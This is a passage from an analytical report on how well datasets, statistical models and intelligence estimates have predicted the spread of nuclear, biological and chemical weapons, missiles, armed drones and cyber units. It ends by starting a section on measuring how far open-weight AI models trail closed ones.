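Reliance on American sources can also leave programmes out. Poor Toulabi cites work by Colgan, Braut-Hegghammer, and Montgomery and Sagan suggesting that influential nuclear datasets under-record weapons activities by countries friendly to the United States. In *American Bias in Global Security Studies Data* (2019), Colgan found problematic judgements that were "arguably biased toward the United States" in three major datasets, including Singh and Way's on nuclear proliferation. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Proliferating Bias?* (2019), asks whether a similar bias affects how American political scientists, who dominate the literature, study nuclear weapons.

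The original chemical and biological data omit Israel's biological weapons, which Poor Toulabi dates from 1948, and Canada's pursuit of biological weapons from 1942 to 1969. They also record Canada's chemical programme as ending in 1946, when the country destroyed its wartime stocks, although Canadian scientists kept working with American and British colleagues on new agents and munitions. Successive Canadian governments refused to acknowledge the offensive side of this work, and the United States had no reason to accuse a partner in its own programme.

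The pattern has exceptions. The original dataset wrongly listed Taiwan, Thailand, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, which were all on good terms with Washington. It also listed Britain and France as possessing biological weapons after 1945, though Poor Toulabi found only that they had pursued them. But the two biological programmes it missed altogether both belonged to friends of the United States.

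### Checks for any record of spread

Several checks suggested by the audit would work as well for datasets on drones, hacking tools or AI models. The first is to trace each entry back to whoever first made the claim and count original sources instead of citations. This is slow, but a compiler can start with the entries that would change a conclusion, or groups of entries with suspiciously identical dates.

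A compiler can publish the reasoning behind each entry along with the sources. Poor Toulabi devotes two chapters to case notes that set out the evidence for each country, how he weighed it, and what other coding a reader might prefer. The notes let readers dispute his coding of Chile as pursuit, though he accepts that one could record a brief period of possession in 1976. Drone Wars UK gives similar short accounts of the evidence for each country with armed drones. The compiler should also publish the exact file behind any statistics, since a reader of Horowitz and Narang's article alone could not have known that the file differed from the printed tables.

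Checking the entries on a list can only find states that are wrongly included, so finding missing states takes a separate search. For weapons programmes, that means looking as hard at a government's allies as at its enemies, and reading sources in more than one language.

Finally, compilers should mark what they do not know in their records, as Poor Toulabi does for China's biological weapons. Statistical models require a value in every cell, though, so he used Horowitz and Narang's coding for states whose status he could not determine. A safer method is to run the calculation twice, once with the doubtful states counted as holders and once without them, and report both results.

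## Statistical models of which states acquire a weapon next

The hazard ratios in the audit come from survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Political scientists use them to study how long states go before acquiring a weapon. They mostly want to know why states arm, but if the causes they find are real and lasting, the same models should also show which states are likely to arm next.

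### How a survival model works

The researcher builds a table with one row for each state in each year. A state stays in the table until it acquires the weapon. France, for example, would have a row for every year until 2019, when it armed its Reapers. Each row records facts about the state in that year, such as its wealth, its form of government and whether it faces an insurgency.

The hazard, h, is the chance that a state acquires the weapon in a given year, given that it has not yet done so. In one common version of the model,

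h = P(acquires in year t, given no acquisition before t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are facts about the state, and the b's are coefficients that a computer chooses to make the recorded acquisitions as probable as possible. The constant a sets the general level of the hazard. When hazards are low, raising x by one multiplies the hazard by about e^b, so if b is 0.7, the hazard roughly doubles.

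A coefficient is statistically significant if an estimate that far from zero would be unlikely when the characteristic it measures had no connection with acquisition. Significance matters for testing a theory, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely a state is to acquire the weapon each year, and few states acquire a major weapon in any one year. In an invented example, 90 democracies each have a 0.3% chance per year of acquiring armed drones, and 90 non-democracies each have a 2.4% chance, eight times as high. Over nine years, about 18 non-democracies and two democracies would acquire them. The effect of regime type would be large and significant, yet a forecaster who named all 90 non-democracies as future owners would be wrong about 72 of them, a precision of 20%.

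Some of the state traits used to predict who will acquire a weapon are also as hard to predict as the acquisition itself. For example, knowing that states facing insurgencies buy drones is of limited help to a forecaster who can't predict the insurgencies.

A model's coefficients also reflect the years in its data, and states' reasons for arming can change. Kaplow argues that why and how countries seek nuclear weapons has shifted over time, largely unnoticed. The proper check is an out-of-sample test, which compares a model's predictions with events not used to build it. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) observe in *Predicting Proliferation* that quantitative studies of nuclear weapons have concentrated on explaining proliferation, and they build a model designed to predict accurately out of sample.

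### What the drone studies found

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, used the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones to test whether states get them because they have reasons to want them or because they have the means. They found support for both explanations. Countries with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies each have their own incentives to do so.

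The later study by Horowitz and colleagues, which covers only armed drones, again found that security threats were only part of the explanation. States seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones. Regime type had no significant effect from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue them and to obtain them.

Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market. The United States rarely sold armed drones and attached conditions on how buyers could use them, while China's conditions were much looser. They report in their 2020 article that 11 of the 18 countries that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019 bought them from China, and that nine of those 11 were non-democracies in the year they first acquired them. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years. Overall, non-democracies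 were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

The explanation fits the facts well, but the contrast with the earlier period is weaker than it looks. Only three countries, all democracies, had armed drones before 2011, so any estimate of what led states to acquire them by then rests on at most three cases. With so few, regime type could have had a large effect without producing a statistically significant result.

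The two studies would also have led a forecaster to different predictions. Mixed regimes were less likely to acquire a weapon in the 2017 results, but non-democracies, a category that usually includes mixed regimes, were more likely to in the 2022 results.

### Missiles

Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, studied 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that a country's probability of procuring ballistic missiles rose nonlinearly with the number of bordering states that had them. Surface-to-air missiles also raised the probability. Barkley's explanation is that ballistic missiles can get past a rival's air defences when aircraft might not, and that a state with good air defences of its own has less to fear from retaliation.

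Barkley also found that the norms associated with the Missile Technology Control Regime made proliferation less likely, though not by enough to offset the effect of armed neighbours. *Climbing the Ladder*, the cruise missile study, found that members of the regime had more sophisticated land-attack cruise missiles than other owners did. The two results are compatible, because Barkley studied which states get missiles, while *Climbing the Ladder* compared the missiles of states that already had them. States with advanced arms industries may also be more likely to join the regime.

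Only states that own cruise missiles can have sophisticated ones, and those states are unusual. The study therefore uses a selection model, which first estimates what makes a state own cruise missiles and then, accounting for that, what makes an owner's arsenal more advanced. From 1991 to 2015, insecurity, expertise from related technologies, and a highly democratic or highly authoritarian government all had positive effects on sophistication. The result for government type resembles the 2017 finding on armed drones.

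### Craig's tests and a list of names

Craig used logistic regression on the National Cyber Capabilities data to test why states have military units for computer network operations. The regression uses the same curve as the formula above, but the outcome is whether a state has a unit in a given year. A state that set one up in 2005 stays in the data and counts as a "yes" every year until 2017. The results are therefore better evidence of what kind of state has a unit than of what made it create one.

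Programming skill, measured by olympiad results, had the largest effect of the significant factors. Craig estimates that a state that is average in every respect has an 11.5% probability of having a unit. Raising programming skill by one standard deviation increases that probability to 32.9%. Raising the number of rival states by one standard deviation increases it from 11.6% to 28.4%. Wealth per person and democracy had no significant effect.

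Having a rival with a cyber unit did not predict whether a state had one itself once Craig controlled for the total number of rivals and other factors. Without those controls, states had their own unit in 31% of the observations where they had such a rival, and in 6% of the rest. Barkley's finding on missiles may not carry over to hacking because a neighbour's missiles are easier to see.

Craig also named the states most likely to set up a unit next, with probabilities that a reader can check.

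| State without a unit in 2017 | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Serbia | 85% |
| Slovakia | 84% |
| Czech Republic | 80% |
| Croatia | 68% |
| Ireland | 63% |

The probabilities estimate how likely each of the five states was to already have a unit in 2017. None of them had one, so they are the states without a unit that the model fitted worst. The probabilities add up to 3.8, which as a forecast would mean that about four of the five will acquire units, but with no date by which they should do so. Craig reads the five as states that are about to catch up, but some may lack a motive that the model leaves out, as Ireland might because it is militarily neutral.

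The thesis reports early signs for two of the five. The Czech Republic was planning a cyber headquarters of 400 to 500 soldiers by 2019, and Croatia announced a cyber command that year. These signs are encouraging, but to judge them we would need to know how many states with low probabilities did the same. The model used only 1,040 of 3,492 possible yearly observations, presumably because the others lacked a figure for at least one factor.

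### Armed drones after 2019

The findings on armed drones concern states' traits rather than named countries, so testing them means checking whether later buyers have those traits. The data of Horowitz and colleagues end in 2019. Drone Wars UK counts 24 states that first gained armed MALE drones from Turkey after the start of 2021. Azerbaijan and Serbia acquired theirs in 2020, between the two periods.

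Drone Wars UK's country entries show 23 states whose first armed drones were clearly Turkish. Ethiopia, Sudan and Uzbekistan have Turkish drones alongside Chinese or Iranian ones, and one of them is probably the twenty-fourth. Nine of the 23 had governments chosen in competitive elections when the drones arrived: Albania, Croatia, Kenya, Kosovo, Malaysia, the Maldives, Niger, Poland and Romania. This classification is rough, and borderline cases such as Niger and Kyrgyzstan could change the count of nine by two or three.

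| New holders | States | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by China, 2011–2019 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Clearly first supplied by Turkey, since 2021 | 23 | about 9 | about 14 |
| All other new holders since 2021 | 10 | about 6 | about 4 |

Non-democracies made up 82% of China's new customers, about 61% of Turkey's, and about 55% of all new holders since 2021. A forecaster who relied on the eightfold difference would have ranked Poland and Romania far too low. Horowitz and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as American sales helped democracies catch up, because in July 2020 the Trump administration had reinterpreted the Missile Technology Control Regime to make drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour easier to export. The gap did narrow, but Turkey armed about nine new democracies, while the United States supplied four: Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

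Security threats were a better predictor. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Somalia were fighting insurgents, Morocco has a conflict over Western Sahara, and Kyrgyzstan had a violent border dispute. About half of the 23 entries mention a conflict or a tense border. But Albania said it would use its drones to help the police, and the Maldives began with patrols at sea. Threats are also so common that a forecaster relying on them would have listed many states that still have not bought armed drones.

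Neighbours may influence the spread of armed drones too. Burkina Faso, Niger, Togo, Mali and Chad all acquired their first armed drones within about fifteen months of one another, and each borders at least one of the others. That looks like the effect Barkley found for missiles, but the cluster could also have come from the jihadist groups operating across the region or from one country selling to all five.

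Technological capacity failed most clearly as a predictor. In the 2017 study, it strongly predicted which states would obtain the most sophisticated drones. Since then, Mali and Burkina Faso, which have almost no aircraft industry, have received both the Bayraktar TB2 and the Akinci, a newer and larger Turkish model. Both countries could buy the aircraft complete and send crews to Turkey for training, so their own engineers did not need to understand it.

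### Why a new supplier upsets the forecast

A model fitted to past purchases describes who bought from the sellers of the time. Suppose that 50 states want armed drones, but the existing sellers will serve only ten of them. The traits of those ten will then predict acquisition in the model. If a new seller offers drones to the other 40, purchases will rise sharply even though the buyers have not changed. In the formula, the new seller raises the constant a, and data on the buyers cannot predict that rise. The coefficients also change if the new seller favours one type of customer, as China did.

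A simple extrapolation shows the size of the error. Eighteen states obtained armed drones in the nine years from 2011 to 2019, or two a year. At that rate, about 12 more would have obtained them between the start of 2021 and November 2026, but Drone Wars UK's country entries show that 33 did.

Horowitz and colleagues dealt with China's arrival as a supplier by estimating the effect of regime type separately before and after 2011, a date they could choose only because they already knew what had happened. In their 2020 article they also named Turkey as a growing supplier. The following year, in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*, Horowitz said that armed drone proliferation was "inevitable because of Chinese exports". The drones did spread, but Turkey supplied most of the new owners.

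Turkey's rise as a supplier gave some warning of the surge in acquisitions that began in 2021. The Turkish army received its first Bayraktar TB2s in March 2016 and was using them against Kurdish militants by September. Qatar ordered six in 2018, and Ukraine received its first in the spring of 2019. Tracking which suppliers could build a cheap armed drone, and which buyers they would refuse, would not have identified Togo or Croatia as customers, but it would have shown several years in advance that the old rate of acquisition was unlikely to last.

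### The argument that drones would spread slowly

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that concerns about the spread of drone warfare were significantly exaggerated. They reasoned that designing and manufacturing advanced weapons takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using the weapons takes trained people, suitable organisations and supporting infrastructure. They examined loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

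*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) gives figures for the people and infrastructure that drones require. A single Reaper or Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. The United States attributed 40% of its drone crashes to human error despite having more experience than anyone else. A military communications satellite programme costs billions of dollars. Gilli and Gilli concluded that even if the price of drones fell, "the employment of drone strikes would still not proliferate". In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they compared counting drones without their infrastructure to counting trains without looking at the railways.

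They were largely right about how hard armed MALE drones are to build. France spent almost 15 years on programmes to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones before it bought Reapers in 2013. Indonesia later cancelled its Black Eagle in 2022 after at least seven years of work, and India ended a programme in January 2024 that had lasted more than a decade. Turkey was the important exception. In May 2016 the Diplomat article cited Turkey's failure to produce its own Predator, an older and simpler American drone than the Reaper, as evidence that other countries were not catching up, but the Turkish army had received its first Bayraktars two months earlier.

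The difficulty of building these drones mainly limited the number of suppliers. There were still many owners, because one successful manufacturer can supply dozens of countries. Drone strikes spread, including in some of the world's poorest countries.

The claim about organisation is partly right. Niger received six Bayraktars in May 2022, while it was still building the base and training the pilots and image analysts. Azerbaijan used its drones within months of ordering them, so quickly that Turkish contractors may have flown them. Suppliers can therefore sell much of the organisation a buyer lacks along with the aircraft. Satellite links, which the Gillis thought most countries would lack, have also reached countries such as Chad, whose Turkish Anka drones have housings for satellite antennas that would let crews in the capital operate them over the far north.

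The Gillis' argument was least accurate for small drones. They expected these to keep spreading but thought armed groups would find mortars and car bombs more cost-effective. Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict* reports that the number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six to 91 between 2018 and 2023. The Gillis also treated loitering munitions as hard to produce, yet Iran, which is neither rich nor well supplied with foreign technology, became a major exporter of one-way attack drones. Their third class, unmanned combat aircraft, lies mostly outside these records, so the spread of Bayraktars and quadcopters is not evidence against their argument about that class.

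The Gillis also argued that even basic defences could defeat drones, which limits the value of having them. Evidence from wars since then is mixed. In 2020 Azerbaijan's drones destroyed Armenian tanks, artillery and Soviet-era air defence systems. Ukraine's Bayraktars almost disappeared after the first months of the Russian invasion, and Ukrainian pilots argued that Reapers would be shot down. The Gillis and three colleagues returned to the question in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), which treats drones as part of a long contest in air warfare between hiding and finding.

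Most countries that had carried out drone strikes by 2016 had done so inside their own borders, and the Gillis thought drone wars between states were not viable in the near future. Azerbaijan used drones in its war with Armenia four years later, but domestic use has remained more common. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties*, written when the group counted 22 new owners since 2021, reports that 15 states had used armed MALE drones within their own borders, more than had used them against targets in other countries.

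## Official and expert forecasts compared with what happened

Governments deciding whether to build a defence usually ask intelligence analysts or a panel of experts for a judgement rather than wait for a statistical model. Between 1995 and 1999, American officials received three such judgements on when a new country would be able to hit the United States with an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM, range over 5,500 kilometres). Enough time has passed to check them against events.

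### Three American forecasts of long-range missiles

The first forecast was the National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), a National Intelligence Estimate, which is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative kind of projection. The Council judged that by November 2010 no country except the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile that "could threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada".

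That wording left out Alaska and Hawaii, although the Council thought North Korea's Taepo Dong-2, then in development, might reach parts of both. The Council estimated that the missile could be operational between 2000 and 2005 at the earliest. It expected a longer-range North Korean missile only after 2010, unless the programme moved faster than the analysts thought possible.

Republicans in Congress found this complacent and created the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, a panel of nine experts led by Donald Rumsfeld. In July 1998 the panel unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran could do enormous damage to the United States "within about five years of a decision" to get the necessary missiles, and that Iraq could do so within ten. It warned that the United States might not know about such a decision for several years. The following month, North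 Korea tried to launch a satellite on a three-stage version of its Taepo Dong-1. The launch failed, but American intelligence had not known about the third stage.

The Council's next estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), judged that by 2015 the United States would "most likely" face an ICBM threat from North Korea, "probably" from Iran and "possibly" from Iraq. The Council also began dating a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, reasoning that a country with one or two missiles could make threats after a single successful test. It acknowledged that this change made its projected dates a few years earlier.

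### What North Korea, Iran and Iraq did

The main judgement of 1995 was correct. North Korea's Taepo Dong-2 failed within a minute of its launch in July 2006, and a satellite launch in April 2009 did not reach orbit. North Korea first tested an ICBM, the Hwasong-14, in July 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *Advances in North Korea’s Missile Program and What Comes Next*. That November it tested the Hwasong-15, which on a normal trajectory could have reached anywhere in the continental United States, according to Brookings' *North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Programs* (2018).

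The Council's forecast proved correct but was badly made. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, criticised the Council for wording its main judgement as a certainty while admitting to substantial uncertainties and gaps in its intelligence. It also found that the Council had presented assumptions as findings and had not explored what would happen if those assumptions failed. One assumption was that an ICBM needs about five years of flight tests. But North Korea tested three ICBMs in 2017, and in April 2018 Kim Jong Un declared further tests unnecessary. The Rumsfeld Commission had anticipated this better, expecting new missile states to accept lower reliability and test less.

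The Commission's timetable is harder to score because its five years ran from a country's decision to acquire an ICBM, and it gave no date for that decision. The Commission wrote that North Korea and Iran each placed a high priority on threatening American territory, which suggested that both had already decided. If so, both should have had an ICBM by mid-2003. *Rumsfeld Reprise?* (Thielmann, 2003) found that no emerging missile state had by then flown a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. On this reading, the Commission's forecast was 14 years too early for North Korea and at least 23 years too early for Iran.

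The Commission would be almost exactly right, however, if the decision that mattered came after Kim Jong Un took power in December 2011, since the Hwasong-14 flew five and a half years later. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they don't know when North Korea made its decision.

The Commission also wrongly expected new ICBMs to come from scaled-up Scud technology. Analysts have traced the engine of the 2017 missiles to a more advanced Soviet design, the RD-250. If they are right, this supports the Commission's claim that foreign assistance was "a fact" and not the "wild card" the Council had called it in 1995.

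Whether the 1999 estimate was right about North Korea depends on what counts as a test. Thielmann notes that the new threshold covered the first flight of either a missile or a space launcher. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, three years before the deadline, on a rocket related to the Taepo Dong-2. If only a missile counts, the forecast was two years too early. The Council had also said North Korea would probably test the Taepo Dong-2 in 1999, but North Korea did not test it until seven years later.

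A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

score = (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If "most likely" means 80%, the forecast about North Korea scores 0.04 when the 2012 satellite launch counts as fulfilling it and 0.64 when it does not.

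The 1999 estimate recorded three opinions on whether Iran would first test an ICBM by 2015. Some analysts thought it very likely, some thought the chance better than even, and some thought it less than even. Iran did not test one, so if those phrases mean 90%, 60% and 40%, the scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16. The most sceptical analysts did best, but a single event cannot show whether they had better judgement or better luck.

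The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran still had no deployed ICBMs, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In March 2026 the US director of national intelligence said that Iran could use its space technology to begin developing a militarily viable ICBM before 2035 if it tried (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The possible date has thus moved from 2003 to 2015 to 2035. The forecasts for Iraq became untestable in 2003, when the American-led invasion removed Iraq's government. The Council had assumed no major political change when it made its projections.

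Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes erred in the other direction. President Trump had been assured that he had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missil​e that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead, according to a New York Times report cited by the political scientist Alex Bollfrass in Good Authority in 2018. In July 2017, PBS reported, the Defense Intelligence Agency shortened its own timeline by two years, to 2018. North Korea tested the Hwasong-15 four months later, though American, South Korean and Japanese analysts doubted that its warhead would have survived re-entry.

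Even the present size of North Korea's ICBM force is uncertain. The Defense Intelligence Agency puts it at 10 missiles or fewer, which fits the 1999 forecast of "a few to tens". But 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) finds that number surprisingly low, given eight years of testing and signs that North Korea has deployed three different types.

### "Could" and "will"

Much of the disagreement in the 1990s came from forecasters answering different questions. A "could" estimate gives the time a country would need if it tried. A "will" estimate also has to judge whether the country will try:

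P(has the missile by a date) = P(decides to build it) × P(succeeds in time, if it decides)

If a country has a 40% chance of deciding to build an ICBM and a 50% chance of then succeeding within 15 years, the chance that it will have one is 20%. The Commission estimated only how long a country would need to succeed, but many readers took its estimate as a forecast of what would happen.

In 1999 the Council mixed statements about what countries could do with statements about what they were likely to do. It wrote that most analysts believed Iraq could test a crude ICBM in a few years if it began at once, but that this was much less likely than a more capable design that would take longer to develop. Some of its own analysts objected that emphasizing what countries "could" do gave too much credence to implausible developments. Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, makes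 the same complaint.

A "could" estimate is useful to someone who needs ten years to build a defence and may get no warning of a hostile decision. But it is almost impossible to refute, because it can be proved wrong only if the country makes a serious attempt and fails.

Vague probability words cause similar problems. The GAO quotes a former vice chairman of the Council as saying that a "small but significant" chance may mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in five to another. A 1993 estimate defined the phrase as 10 to 30%, but the 1995 estimate gave no numbers.

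### The case that the missile threat was declining

Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *The Declining Ballistic Missile Threat* (2003) that the threat was shrinking. He counted 2,130 long-range missiles in the world, 47% fewer than in 1987. The number of intermediate-range missiles (3,000 to 5,500 kilometres) had fallen from 778 to 20, mainly because of a treaty between Washington and Moscow. Eight countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers had been developing missiles of medium range or longer in 1987, but only five were in 2003.

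These counts mostly measure how many missiles existing owners held. But more countries were acquiring medium-range missiles, which fly 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres. India, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea had all developed or obtained them since 1989, and Cirincione called this the most significant proliferation threat. His evidence is therefore stronger for a decline in the damage a missile attack could do to the United States than for a decline in the spread of missiles.

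In 2003 he correctly noted that the Commission's five years had passed without an ICBM test by North Korea or Iran. He also wrote that North Korea might build a missile able to reach the continental United States within ten years, though he considered the obstacles formidable. North Korea took 14 years to do so. The director of national intelligence now says that its ICBMs can reach American soil.

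Cirincione's survey counted states, but armed groups have since become an important part of the spread of missiles. Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) reports that Iran has passed ballistic missile technology to armed groups in Lebanon, Yemen, Iraq, Gaza and Syria, and has trained some of them to build missiles from simple parts and a few imported components. Since October 2023 the Houthis have fired ballistic missiles from Yemen at Israel, more than 1,500 kilometres away. In 2003 only seven states had land-based missiles in that range class.

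The American estimates missed this too, partly because of their scope. The Council's 1995 estimate excluded drones and terrorist attacks, and the 1999 estimate considered armed groups only as users of means other than missiles. The Council's forecast for cruise missiles was more accurate. In 1995 it expected several countries, some of them hostile, to acquire land-attack cruise missiles by 2005. Pakistan first tested one in August 2005, and Ukrainian prosecutors revealed the same year that smugglers had shipped a dozen Soviet-made ones to Iran.

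### Whether export controls slowed the spread

The Council expected the Missile Technology Control Regime to keep limiting transfers. It credited the regime with helping to end missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa and with delaying those of Libya, India and Pakistan. It also thought the regime could not stop engineers from sharing what they knew or block most dual-use technology.

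*The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania thesis, tests the regime's record using a dataset of every country's ballistic missiles as of May 2017. It concludes that the regime slowed the spread of missiles and kept new missile powers to relatively basic designs. It also lists weaknesses: Middle Eastern countries were largely outside the regime, imported missiles helped buyers start their own programmes, and some members undermined the rules.

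North Korea flew its first ICBM two months after the data ended, so the claim about basic designs soon needed an exception. The claim about the rate has held up better but is harder to prove, because the slowdown could have other causes. More than 30 countries had acquired ballistic missiles by 1995, so many countries that wanted Scuds already had them. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also changed their systems of government around the time they gave up their programmes.

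The comparison between customers is more persuasive. Pakistan and Iran could buy from North Korea, which ignored the regime, and both obtained medium-range missiles. Libya struggled to buy technology and, by 1995, had produced only unguided rockets with a range of about 200 kilometres. This suggests export controls work as long as every capable supplier observes them, although United Nations sanctions also hindered Libya. Barkley's statistical finding that the regime's norms reduced proliferation is consistent with this.

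### Nuclear forecasts since 1963

The longest record of forecasts is for nuclear weapons. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared that "unless we are successful" there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were five in 1970, or six counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons. India's 1974 test brought the total to six or seven by 1975, and there are nine today. Logan, a foreign policy analyst at the Cato Institute, cites Kennedy's remark as one of many false alarms about nuclear tipping points and cascades. Yusuf (2009), a Brookings paper also called *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed forecasts since the start of the Cold War and found persistent errors, mostly on the pessimistic side, with independent experts more prone to them.

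Using declassified archives, Bollfrass found that American and British intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90% of the time, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. This is compatible with Yusuf's finding because Yusuf reviewed predictions of the future, while Bollfrass examined how well agencies tracked programmes' progress. Analysts can overestimate how many countries will seek the bomb and still underestimate the progress of the few that do. The 90% figure may also overstate the agencies' skill if it includes many countries with no weapons programme, since those are easy to assess correctly.

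Scoring forecasts also depends on dates that historians dispute. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, point out that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous and that researchers seldom check whether other plausible dates would change their findings. They also criticise studies for overlooking bureaucratic influence and motives such as prestige. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts have kept a biased reading of nuclear history, which would help explain why repeated false alarms did not change their expectations.

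### One drone forecast and one cyber forecast

In May 2014 the journalist Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One, a defence news site, that virtually every country would be able to build or acquire missile-firing drones within ten years. The article's headline was that every country would have them. Drone Wars UK counted 43 states with armed medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones at the end of 2023 and 48 in March 2025, about a quarter of the world's countries, so the headline was far too early. The claim that countries would be able to get them was much closer to the truth, since Turkey has sold armed drones to some of the world's poorest states.

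Lawrence Gershwin, the US intelligence community's senior officer for science and technology, told Congress in June 2001 that for the next five to ten years only states seemed to have the discipline and resources to fully develop the ability to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. As far as public evidence shows, the forecast held. The most prominent case before 2011 was Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

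The forecast held up less well after its deadline. In May 2021 a criminal gang's ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. The gang had reached only the company's business computers, and the company itself stopped the pipeline. The attack showed that criminals could disrupt infrastructure without needing the skill to control industrial machinery, a possibility Gershwin's wording did not cover.

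### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Outcome | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy: ten nuclear powers, then 15 or 20, unless prevention works | 1963 | 1970 and 1975 | Five or six, then six or seven | Too early, but conditional |
| National Intelligence Council: no new ICBM threat to the 48 states | 1995 | 2010 | None until 2017 | None |
| National Intelligence Council: Taepo Dong-2 operational at the earliest | 1995 | 2000–2005 | First flight, a failure, in 2006 | Too early |
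| Rumsfeld Commission: North Korea and Iran | 1998 | Five years from a decision | North Korea 2017, Iran none | Too early if already decided; wrong route |
| National Intelligence Council: North Korea "most likely" | 1999 | 2015 | Satellite 2012, ICBM 2017 | Two years too early, or none; wrong route |
| National Intelligence Council: Iran "probably" | 1999 | 2015 | No ICBM test | Too early |
| Gershwin: only states can attack infrastructure | 2001 | 2006–2011 | No known exception | None |
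| Cirincione: missile threat declining | 2003 | None given | Fewer missiles, but armed groups gained them | Wrong actors |
| Defense One: every country has armed drones | 2014 | 2024 | About a quarter | Too early |
| US intelligence: at least four years to stop North Korea | 2017 | 2021 | Hwasong-15 in November 2017 | Too late |

Another forecast was more plainly wrong about the actors. The 1996 *Arms Control Today* article *The new politics of missile proliferation* summarised several studies as showing that, beyond the five recognised nuclear powers, only India, Israel and Japan were in a position to develop an ICBM. All three had the technology, but North Korea, which was not on the list, had a stronger motive and went on to develop one.

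The table cannot fairly show how often forecasts are wrong, because these are well-known forecasts and people remember the ones that caused arguments. It suggests that forecasts of when a country will acquire a capability tend to be too early, except when the country is already close to success.

### Warnings that prompt prevention

Kennedy qualified his forecast with the words "unless we are successful", and governments then worked to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons that he feared. Most states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. His numbers were wrong, but they may have been a good estimate of what would have happened without these efforts.

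If people act on a warning about a weapon and the weapon does not spread, that is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is sound. If it is sound, the weapon has a 60% chance of spreading if nobody acts and a 20% chance if somebody does. If it is a false alarm, the chance is 5% either way. When nobody acts and the weapon does not spread, the probability that the warning was sound falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95), or 30%. When somebody acts and the weapon does not spread, it falls only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95), or 46%.

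A warning that may prompt preventive action is easier to judge if the forecaster states separately what will happen with and without that action, and also forecasts earlier steps that would be visible even if the action succeeded. Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons implied that many states were interested in the bomb, and archives have since confirmed that some, such as Sweden, had explored building one.

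The same problem affects the latest forecast for Iran. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could have 60 ICBMs by 2035, more than North Korea. The next month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear and missile sites, and in 2026 they attacked again. If Iran has no ICBMs in 2035, analysts will disagree about whether the bombing stopped a programme or Iran was never going to have one.

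## Tests of how far openly available AI models trail the best

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight AI model and test it. Outsiders can therefore know these models the way they know a missile that has flown, while much of what they know about hacking tools is closer to a glimpse at a parade. Evaluators give the same tasks to open-weight and closed models, compare the scores, and convert the difference into time. The result is the capability lag. For any score S,

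lag(S) = date an open-weight model first reaches S − date a closed model first reached S

A six-month lag means that an open-weight model matched what the best closed model could do on that test six months earlier. Defenders with access to the closed model have roughly that long to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can run an equally capable model privately.

### Which dates to subtract

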